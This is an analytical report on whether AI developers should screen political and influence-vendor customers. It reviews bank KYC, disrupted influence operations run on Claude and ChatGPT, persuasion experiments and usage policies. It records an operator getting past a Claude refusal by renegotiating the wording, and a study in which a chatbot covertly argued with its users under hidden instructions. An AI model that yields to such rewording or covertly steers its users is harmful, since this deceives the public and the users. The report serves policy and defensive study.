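# Know-your-customer screening of political and influence clients by AI developers

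## What customer screening is and why it is proposed here

Know-your-customer (KYC) screening means finding out who a customer is, who is behind it and how it will use a service, before the sale and throughout the relationship. Banks have done this for decades, mainly to stop criminals from moving money through their accounts. More recently, researchers and technology companies have proposed versions of it for artificial intelligence. One version raises the question of whether companies that sell access to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time) should find out if a buyer sells political persuasion, and for whom.

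Global Voices' *Private firms profiting from your vote* counts over 500 firms worldwide that sell political influence services, including consultants, software providers, data brokers and technology firms. In 2023 Argentina's Frente de Todos coalition paid Digital Ads S.A.S. for communications content, and Indonesian parties hired "buzzer" agencies to spread their messages on social media. Even in Argentina and the UK, where parties must declare their campaign spending, the invoices often show very little of what the firm did.

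A political client is a party, campaign, advocacy group or consultancy that uses a model to win political support. An influence vendor is a firm that sells persuasion or opinion-shaping to clients, openly or covertly. A campaign consultancy can be both a political client and an influence vendor. The paying client is whoever commissions and funds the vendor's work. An influence operation is a deceptive effort to shape opinion that hides who is behind it. Most political clients and many influence vendors never run influence operations.

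The argument for looking at the customer starts from that last definition. A request for forty short posts against a pension reform reads the same whether it comes from a trade union or from a contractor for a foreign government posing as local pensioners. The difference is the concealed sponsor, who may not appear anywhere in the prompt. A text filter can catch users who reveal their intent, for instance by asking for a set of fake personas, but it has much less evidence about the others. However, unions are far more common customers than such contractors, so a developer that asks political buyers who they are will mostly be questioning people doing lawful work.

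### How banks do it

The practice grew out of American bank-secrecy law. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people conducting them and keep records, according to *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers the act. The Group of Seven set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and its 40 recommendations now give member countries a common framework for national law. Many American banks already knew their customers informally when four regulators proposed formal programmes in December 1998, as the Congressional Research Service's *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* records. One of the four, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), received 254,394 comments, of which 105 were in favour. Most of the comments came from private citizens who saw the proposal as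 an invasion of privacy. The FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* withdrew the proposal in March 1999. Congress still strengthened customer identification in the PATRIOT Act of 2001, and since May 2018 US banks have also had to identify the people who own their corporate customers.

Banks now screen customers in five steps. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* describes the American version, and CFATF, the task force's Caribbean sister body, publishes the international text as *Recommendation 10*.

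1. Identify the customer. The bank takes a name and other particulars and checks them against reliable, independent documents or data. If someone opens the account for a company, the bank also checks who that person is and whether the company gave them the authority.

2. Find the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Under the American rule, as FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explain it, this covers every individual with 25 percent or more of the equity, plus one person who runs the firm, so each company has between one and five. Indirect stakes add up. In FinCEN's example Betty holds 20 percent of the customer through one company and 16⅔ percent through another, which makes 36⅔ percent, and she counts. Carl has only a 16⅔ percent stake and does not. The bank may take the customer's word for all this unless it has reason to doubt it.

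3. Understand the purpose. The bank asks what the account is for and what business it should expect to see, partly because step five is impossible without an answer.

4. Rate the risk. FATF's examples of warning signs include nominee shareholders, an ownership structure too complex for the business, and payments from unknown third parties. A higher rating brings enhanced due diligence, meaning deeper checks reserved for riskier customers: where the money came from, why the customer wants a given transaction, whether senior management approves the relationship.

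5. Monitor and report. The bank compares transactions with what it knows of the customer and keeps its records current. It sends suspicions to a government financial intelligence unit and may not tell the customer that it has done so. A bank that cannot complete the earlier steps must refuse the account or close it.

Step two fits influence work least well. The client who commissions a covert campaign often owns no part of the vendor, so a 25 percent ownership test would miss that client even if the vendor filled in the form honestly. FATF's definition, which BIS (the Bank for International Settlements) reproduces, is wider and includes a natural person "on whose behalf a transaction is being conducted". That comes closer to describing a paying client, but the client may well be a party or a ministry rather than a natural person.

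### Four routes to a model

A bank deals directly with its account holder, but whether a model developer deals directly with the person using the model depends on how that person reaches it.

The most familiar route is a chat subscription. The developer runs the application, so it has the account details, the payment and, subject to its own retention rules, the conversations. But it sees each subscriber as an individual, so five employees of a consultancy with personal subscriptions look like five unconnected people. Identity checks have begun to appear on this route. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the controls that model providers already have, notes that Anthropic's privacy policy allows for collecting identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances. However, *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End*, a newsletter article from Intelligence Briefing, reported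 that Anthropic's then-upcoming identity requirement left out business and enterprise accounts and the API, which a professional firm is more likely to use.

An API is the interface through which a customer's own software calls a model. API customers are usually organisations, and the developer can trace requests to their accounts. Ansari found some form of this tracing at all four providers surveyed, but warned that an authenticated account is "not full regulatory KYC". A login shows that the same customer has returned, but not who owns the customer or what it sells. The records can also be limited. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and under its arrangements with some customers it keeps no content. OpenAI has gone a little further by verifying organisations that use its API. In IT Brew (2025), the consultant Sean McHale compared this change to the KYC rules for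 cryptocurrency and thought it could help track people who use models to spread disinformation.

Many organisations buy models through a cloud marketplace instead. Anthropic lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as places to get Claude Fable 5, alongside its own applications and platform. In these cases, the cloud company has the contract with the customer, and what reaches the developer depends on terms between the two firms, which can differ considerably between models. For earlier models on Bedrock, prompts and outputs stayed inside Amazon's systems, but InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, describes a different arrangement in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which also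 covers the newer Fable 5.1. Under it, AWS stores the traffic for up to 30 days, reviews what its classifiers flag and does not pass the traffic to the model's developer. AWS still has a Bedrock setting for sharing data with model providers, which some models require. A developer that receives every prompt this way learns how the model is being used, but not necessarily who is paying for the work.

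The last route is through another company's product. Suppose a software firm builds a model into a tool for writing campaign emails and sells the tool to two hundred campaigns. The developer has one customer, the software firm, and sees one stream of requests. Intelligence Briefing suggests that the firm selling the finished product should check identities and pass the results to the developer, since checking every user at the model level would mean rebuilding most applications. This is practical, but the firm would be checking the people it earns its money from. According to IT Brew, OpenAI's guidance to companies that build on its models includes "knowing your customer", but as advice, which is much weaker than a duty.

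### From computing power to model users

KYC entered AI policy through companies that sell computing power, and the original concern was hacking. In January 2021, after the SolarWinds breach of US government networks, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), that effort stalled under industry pressure and was later revived with a new focus on the training of large AI models.

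Egan and Heim (2023) worked out the idea in most detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their scheme sets a threshold for the total number of computing operations a customer uses, at about the amount needed to train the leading models of the day. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations, so they can tell when a customer is nearing the threshold without reading its code or data. At that point the provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, ask what the computing power was for, and report customers that matched a government list of high-risk profiles. The provider could also cut off access if something went wrong, which is impossible with a chip already shipped abroad. The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies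 to identify account holders and their beneficial owners, and to report when foreign customers trained large models, including customers who came through resellers.

Egan and Heim mention electoral interference among the risks that worried people at the time, but their scheme would not have addressed it. The scheme excluded the everyday running of finished models, and an influence vendor does not train models large enough to meet its threshold. GPT-4, their example of a model at the threshold, cost an estimated $50 million to train.

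Checking the people who use models is a separate but equally old proposal. Microsoft's May 2023 paper *Governing AI* proposed that model developers "know the cloud" their models run on and that, for some sensitive uses, the cloud operator know the customers accessing the model. It left open who should collect and keep the data. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes how cloud companies could check AI developers and how AI developers could check users who want harmful capabilities in fields such as synthetic biology or cybersecurity. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) shows what a thorough version might involve. A security firm that wanted a model's advanced hacking skills for defence would apply for access, and the developer or a third party would verify its legal status, assess its internal controls and run background checks on named staff.

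The two proposals share a name but work differently. Ansari points out that checks on training involve large, identifiable customers who commit to long computing jobs, whereas checks on use involve a great many small requests, many of them generated by software. Checks on use may also intrude more on privacy, because a cloud company can count chip-hours without knowing what a customer is working on, but a developer that monitors use may have to read what people write. BlueDot Impact worries that verification would tie people's identities to conversations in which they confide as they would in a therapist, add costs for AI companies, and make access harder for some users.

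Screening political clients is a form of user check, but it extends such checks beyond dangerous capabilities. A developer that vets cyber defenders is restricting a capability that few customers need and some could use to do great damage. Drafting a leaflet requires no special access, and the text itself is mostly harmless, so any reason to ask political clients extra questions has to be what they might conceal about the sponsor or the scale at which they work. This case seems harder to make than the one for biology or hacking, and evidence that dangerous capabilities warrant know-your-customer checks does not automatically apply to it.

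### Money laundering and spyware

Covert influence resembles money laundering in how the people behind it hide. Launderers move funds through many accounts so that nobody can trace them. A government can similarly distance itself from an influence campaign by hiring a consultancy, which hires a content firm, which opens an API account. But laundered money comes from crime by definition, so a bank that finds some knows there is a problem. A developer that discovers a customer selling political persuasion has not yet found a problem, because that is a normal business.

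Commercial spyware, which firms sell to governments for secretly reading a target's phone, is a closer comparison in who gets hurt, because the victim is not a party to the sale. Buyer and seller can both be content while a journalist loses her sources, or while voters read posts from a hundred invented neighbours. Sellers therefore can't rely on customer complaints to reveal the harm, as they might in other markets, and have to ask about the buyer instead. But spyware firms have few clients and negotiate each contract, so licensing each export is at least conceivable. Frontier models are general tools that customers mostly buy by filling in a web form. No developer could examine those purchases one at a time, so anything it borrows from the spyware trade will only work on a small group of customers it has already identified.

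## Influence clients and what AI adds to their work

The lawful trade in political persuasion is fairly mundane. Pollsters find out which voters are undecided and why. Consultancies turn the findings into a message, advertising agencies buy space for it, and software firms sell the voter databases and mailing tools that deliver it. A language model can help with nearly every part of this work. It can draft a fundraising email, translate a leaflet, summarise a few hundred survey comments or write code to clean up a voter file.

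Outsiders rarely see that kind of work, and mostly notice a campaign's use of AI when the campaign publishes synthetic video. In October 2025, a year before the US midterms, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an advert in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, spoke a line that the real Schumer had given to a reporter for print. The same month, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted, and then deleted, an AI-made video attacking Zohran Mamdani. Both videos drew complaints, and people knew who was responsible because each sponsor had published under its own name.

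A single consultant can do both open and covert work. Steve Kramer, who had recently done paid work for Dean Phillips's presidential campaign, commissioned robocalls in January 2024 that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary. The campaign said it knew nothing about the calls. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million.

### Nine operations that ran on Claude

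Investigators grade influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before joining OpenAI. Category One content stays within one community on one platform. Category Two content usually appears on several platforms, with no sign that real users have picked it up. In Category Three, some real users have picked it up. Category Four content crosses into another medium, such as radio or the press. In Category Five, a celebrity or politician takes up the content, and Category Six operations bring about a policy change or a risk of violence. The scale measures how far content spreads, so an operation can score high without having changed anyone's mind.

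Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Operator | Suspected client | Scale | Reach (Breakout category) | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence arm, reportedly under Russian foreign intelligence | Daily output through a radio station and Telegram | Four | Tip from the investigators All Eyes on Wagner |
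| LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency | Unconfirmed; perhaps customers with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Rwanda | About 70 fake news sites, at least 8,913 articles, over 300 X accounts | Two | Ongoing investigation of influence operations in the region |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Not named; one request favoured Malaysia's prime minister | About 1,000 fake X accounts; voter targeting in 222 constituencies | Two | Internal detection |
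| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Outlets including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Articles, captions and scripts for audiences on several continents | No category; from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to broadcast copy | Internal detection |
| People working in or for three Iranian state propaganda bodies | The same three bodies | Campaign plans, personas and content; one body used over 100 channels | Three | Internal investigation |
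| One person in Gaibandha, Bangladesh | None shown; content favoured the Awami League party | 29 Claude accounts, at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three | Internal investigation |
| A network including at least four media staff of the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK | MEK leadership, probably | Over 500 channels scraped, about 51,944 messages analysed | Two | Internal investigation |
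| One Kenyan marketer | Unidentified; plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition | Posts in batches of 50 | One | Tip from OpenAI |
| One person working for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | UAE government officials | About 300 fake accounts, a front NGO, ghost-written UN testimony | Three | Internal investigation |

States or state media were behind four of these operations. Three came from businesses (LKM, BBS and the Kenyan marketer). Anthropic could study how each business used Claude, but it did not name a paying client for any of them. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or novel, so the proportions in the table may be quite different from those in the trade as a whole.

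Seven of the nine investigations began with Anthropic's own detection or research, and the other two with tips. Anthropic doesn't attribute any of them to an identity check. This is weak evidence against screening, because a sign-up form can reveal only what its questions cover.

### Three commercial operators

LKM's roughly 70 websites looked like independent local newsrooms in different countries. They published in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. LKM registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran the sites from one deployment, which let Anthropic connect them to a single account. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts, many with AI-generated faces, posted comments.

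Much of the work was automatic. LKM's system prompted Claude to rewrite real news stories in a fixed format and length, with three or four links to other pages on the site, which help a site rank higher in search results. It sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, and it added political angles to stories that had none. The main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the DRC.

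Anthropic concluded that LKM wrote for whoever was paying. The best evidence of a customer comes from the DRC, where the network published 318 articles that typically supported the government. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles on the conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of one another. But the DRC articles were under 4 percent of the total, and Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned them. Some of the rest may have been meant to attract search traffic or to make the sites look like real newspapers.

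BBS sold a platform instead of articles. Its documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", but BBS publicly presented the product as a defensive tool against disinformation. BBS used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards that combined census data with millions of voter records to target people in every Malaysian parliamentary constituency with messages about race, religion and royalty. Another part of the system ran fake X accounts. It "warmed up" each account with ordinary behaviour before use, regularly changed the account's IP address and let an operator set how many artificial views a target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account.

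The platform also supplied a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which republished Russian and Chinese state media with the attribution removed. Claude refused some requests, including one for a dossier it identified as political defamation, but the operator then negotiated milder wording and continued. BBS pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. The request about the prime minister suggests whom the work was meant to please, but it is far from enough to show who paid for it.

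The Kenyan marketer ran a much smaller business. The marketer gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and asked for 50 posts that looked like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The marketer reused the template word for word to advertise retail brands, and one promotion included a link in every fifth post. Anthropic found the account after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform.

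This case is awkward for screening political clients because the marketer could truthfully have described the business as retail marketing, and LKM could truthfully have called itself an advertising agency. A developer that sorts customers by industry at sign-up would probably have grouped both with thousands of harmless firms.

### What the operators used the model for

In most of these cases the operators already had their opinions and used the model to help produce content. The Bangladeshi operator, working alone, wrote a program that had Claude generate 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image prompts at a time, then turned the results into videos and scheduled them up to a month ahead. The Russian state-media staff used Claude as a sub-editor, which let one person produce what would normally take a team.

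Some of the work was closer to office administration. The coordinator in the Central African Republic generated employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The coordinator also scored radio staff on their articles and asked Claude which ones to fire. The UAE operator used a master file of instructions across hundreds of sessions, so no single prompt had to explain the mission.

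OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described a "gray zone" of prompts, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Anthropic often got that context from the operators themselves. The Iranian users hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation, which more careful operators might not do.

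### Contractors and false fronts at OpenAI

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts probably run by the social media team of a private Chinese technology company. The company worked for provincial governments in China. OpenAI doesn't serve China, so the team connected through VPNs. They asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for comments and comic strips in which ordinary Americans complained that AI data centres were raising their electricity bills. X accounts that were probably fake posted these with links to genuine news stories about power prices.

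The comments could have passed for those of real householders, but the work reports that the team had ChatGPT edit were more revealing. They covered how to build believable personas, keep backup accounts and avoid Facebook's detection systems.

OpenAI gave the activity a low rating, Category One. The company needs data centres and related accounts had targeted it, so it had an interest in presenting the case as significant. That is a reason for some caution about its view that the case mattered, but it also makes the low rating more believable.

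OpenAI exposed the Russian operation "Stop News" in October 2024 and caught it again a year later. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), the activity looked like the work of a marketing company, which was also trying other developers' tools to make videos. Together with the Kenyan case, this suggests that a customer banned by one developer can simply move to another.

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI reported operations that put more effort into fake institutions than into fake crowds. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. Investigators sampled 36 articles published under its experts' names and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to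 write posts promoting the site.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two more operations on 8 October. OpenAI called the Russian one "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, an invented person who supposedly ran a Latin American think tank named the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the centre's local researchers apparently did honest work without knowing their employer was Russian. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, noted that they also asked about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. Anthropic connected Politology to the radio operation in the Central African Republic.

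The operators said in their internal reports that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. A Polish news story about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

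The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists and pitched their articles to editors. Antoniuk reported that it placed almost 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI thought it looked like a commercial, for-hire campaign but could not identify the firm or its client. The model may have made a real difference in this case. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the model gave the writers English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago.

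### How far the operations got

Few of these campaigns found much of an audience. Of the eight that Anthropic placed on the Breakout Scale, only the radio operation rose above Category Three. Johnson reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above One or Two. OpenAI rated Bogus Bylines Four for its articles. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operation's social media comments received only a Two. Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI rated Five.

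The campaigns that did spread relied on outlets that already had an audience. OpenAI reviewed 30 operations from two and a half years and found that those that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Anthropic likewise saw the widest genuine reach when state broadcasters carried the material. When OpenAI announced its first takedowns, Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could produce more content and better translations but couldn't solve the main problem of getting it in front of people credibly. Models have become much better in the two years since, but this doesn't seem to have changed much.

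The ratings are less precise than they appear. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three, citing some signs that real audiences had picked up the material. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. If Anthropic had interpreted the categories as OpenAI did, it might have rated the operation a Two.

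Developers also see a biased sample. They can sometimes ban an operation while it is still preparing its material, so its low reach is partly a result of the early ban. The operations they never notice may be better run. Operators' own figures don't help much either, because operators have superiors or customers to impress. BBS's dashboard counted views that its fake accounts had generated, and the Dark Clark team took credit for events it had nothing to do with.

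### Persuasion in experiments

A campaign that does get someone's attention might use a model to argue with them directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest tests of this. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale, discussed one issue for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated the statements again. The effect is the difference between this group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

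A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 percent of their effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what made models more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than one point. That is a poor result for vendors such as BBS that sell detailed voter targeting. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

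Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from its main body of text, mattered most for the open-weight models. The researchers first trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which produced no reliable gain. They then built a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to cause the largest shift. This raised the opinion shift produced by Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded the result for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models.

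This finding weakens one argument for screening, because an influence vendor that can't get access to a frontier model may be able to make a small one nearly as persuasive. But the predicting model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 conversations with measured changes in opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test what a vendor could do with only a laptop and a downloaded model.

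In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. In the United States, about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements usually achieve, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, around ten points among voters who favoured the other side.

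Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, so the effects may not carry over to a real campaign. People in both this study and Hackenburg's had also agreed to spend several minutes on politics, which is longer than most voters would spend discussing it with a stranger.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that agreement. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, while the comparison group's chatbot was unmodified. At the end, some of the comparison group had one openly persuasive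 conversation on the same subject.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This was roughly a tenth of the 0.36 standard deviation shift from a single open conversation, largely because there were few opportunities to make the covert argument. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered the argument.

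The weak result doesn't seem to be due to the model's ability to argue. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a similarly instructed chatbot, and it shifted their views by 0.168 standard deviations. But the main experiment is a closer match for a company secretly steering its own assistant than for an outside vendor. A vendor like LKM has no assistant that people already use every day, so it would have to find an audience first, and that audience would probably trust it less.

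### From attitudes to votes

None of these experiments measured actual votes. Velez and colleagues came closest by treating support for a $1,500 monthly income as a yes vote in a hypothetical referendum and any other response as a no vote. The open conversation moved 21 percent of these votes in the intended direction when measured immediately afterwards. Covert persuasion moved 1 percent, with a margin of error that easily includes zero.

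Estimating an election effect from an experiment means multiplying the measured effect by the share of voters who would have the conversation and by the fraction of the effect that lasts. If a campaign gets one voter in 200 to talk to its chatbot, moves each of them by ten points on a 100-point scale, and keeps 40 percent of that shift until polling day, the average shift across the electorate is 0.02 points. Some of the people who moved will have stayed on the same side or won't vote. These inputs are hypothetical except for the 40 percent, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month. A campaign that reached half the electorate would have a hundred times the effect. The effect therefore depends heavily on distribution, and a vendor's claim to have a persuasive model is weak evidence that it can deliver votes.

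Later work has gone beyond opinions to actions, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports the result stated in its title. A few people who act can matter more to a campaign than many who slightly change their minds, so averages across the electorate may leave out part of what clients are buying.

They also miss harm to particular people. Two operations could each have put someone in danger without changing any votes. In the MEK case, operators had Claude study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and imitate the activist in live conversations, including with contacts inside Iran, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved. The operators also kept profiles of people in Iran that included their arrest histories. The coordinator in the Central African Republic asked Claude for text naming real individuals as militants so that security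 forces would act against them, and Claude refused to write it.

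## Deciding which clients and uses to screen

A developer that wants to screen political clients can choose which customers to screen by who they are, what they do with the model, or how much they produce. These tests identify quite different groups, and most of the operators described above would have been missed by at least one of them.

### Client, use or scale

Screening by type of client is the easiest method to run. The developer asks new business customers what they do and puts parties, campaigns, advocacy groups and consultancies on a list for further questions. It can do this before the first prompt and without reading anyone's work. But the method depends on how a business is labelled, so it mostly finds firms that don't hide their political work. Labels would not have identified LKM or BBS, and the Bangladeshi operator had no company at all. A campaign consultancy that used the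 model only for payroll, however, would have to answer every question.

A developer that screens by use looks for an activity, such as writing messages to voters, regardless of who the customer is or how it is labelled. LKM would have come into scope with its first political article. However, the developer has to learn about the use from the customer's declaration or from the traffic, and under some API and cloud arrangements it never sees the traffic.

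The use that triggers screening also has to be much narrower than "politics". Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent contained a request that broke Anthropic's election rules. A developer that questioned everyone who raised these topics would go through nearly 2,900 conversations for each violation. The violation rate is rough, since 0.002 percent of 250,000 is only five conversations, and it leaves out the API, where professional vendors are more likely to work. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, a political topic alone would be a poor reason to screen a client.

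Egan and Heim used scale to decide which buyers of computing power to screen, but scale works less well for text. If each of LKM's 8,913 articles took 2,000 tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill), the whole network used about 18 million, which is not much for a business customer. Operators can also split their work across accounts, as the one in Bangladesh did with 29. Audience size is a better measure than the amount of text, and the developer can at least ask about it. Even so, a party that emails two million members will exceed any threshold. Scale seems most useful for exempting small customers from screening and of little use for finding dishonest ones.

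### What developers allow now

Developers' rules mostly cover how customers may use their models. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes these rules from policies on how the model itself behaves. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but don't forbid customers from using them to write something rude. A model may also well produce text that its developer's use policy forbids.

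OpenAI has the strictest rules on campaigning. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. A help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. No user, including a volunteer with no official role, may use OpenAI's services to mass-produce campaign emails or posts, to work out which voter should get which message, or to run a public chatbot for a campaign. The ban applies to segmented messages even if a person checks them before they go out.

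Campaigns can still use the model for internal work, such as summarising polls, writing code, analysing a budget, suggesting slogans or drafting a speech for someone to deliver. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) kept the ban in October, shortly before the US midterms, while norms for AI in politics were still developing. OpenAI wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt.

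The boundary is unclear in places. OpenAI gives no number for "scaled". It allows translation, but a translated leaflet is campaign material. Similarly, a candidate who gets help with a speech can email the text to every supporter.

Anthropic used to be just as strict. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes a policy that barred customers from using Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to ask for votes or donations. In August 2025 the company narrowed the ban to uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved "voter and campaign targeting", according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) shows that by April 2026 the company treated requests for campaign content as legitimate. Anthropic tested its models on 300 harmful election requests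 and 300 legitimate ones, and a model that refused to write campaign material scored lower.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that campaigns also no longer face a blanket ban on targeting under the Anthropic policy that took effect on 12 November. An honest campaign can now have Claude write a different message for each group of voters, as long as it respects privacy law and Anthropic's other rules.

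Those other rules concentrate on deception. Anthropic already prohibited influence operations under several headings, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) puts those restrictions in one section that also covers commercial deception. The current *Usage Policy* forbids fake personas, networks of sites that only look independent, and intentionally hiding who sponsors a message meant to influence the public or officials. It also forbids building tools for such campaigns or selling them as a service. These prohibitions describe BBS and LKM rather well, and Anthropic drew on the past year's influence cases when it wrote the update.

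The other four developers have no specific rule against campaigning. "No specific ban" means that only the developer's general rules apply. The sources for the table are Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) and Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025). SpaceXSI, which makes Grok, was formerly called xAI.

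| Developer | Open mass campaigning | Matching messages to voters | Public campaign chatbots | Rules on deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans it | Bans it | Bans them | Bans fake endorsements, fake comments and similar activity |
| Anthropic | No specific ban | No specific ban since November 2026 | Must disclose that they are AI | Bans fake personas, hidden sponsors and selling deceptive campaigns |
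| Google | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing output off as purely human work |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban | Bans disinformation, impersonation and fake engagement |
| SpaceXSI | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban | Bans fake accounts, deceptive impersonation and misleading people about AI use |
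| Mistral AI | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban | Bans deliberately misleading content, including falsehoods that undermine a political process |

Some of these rules have limits that the table doesn't show. Mistral's policy doesn't cover its open models, or its products when they run on a customer's or partner's own infrastructure. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so Meta can't see what most of its users do with it.

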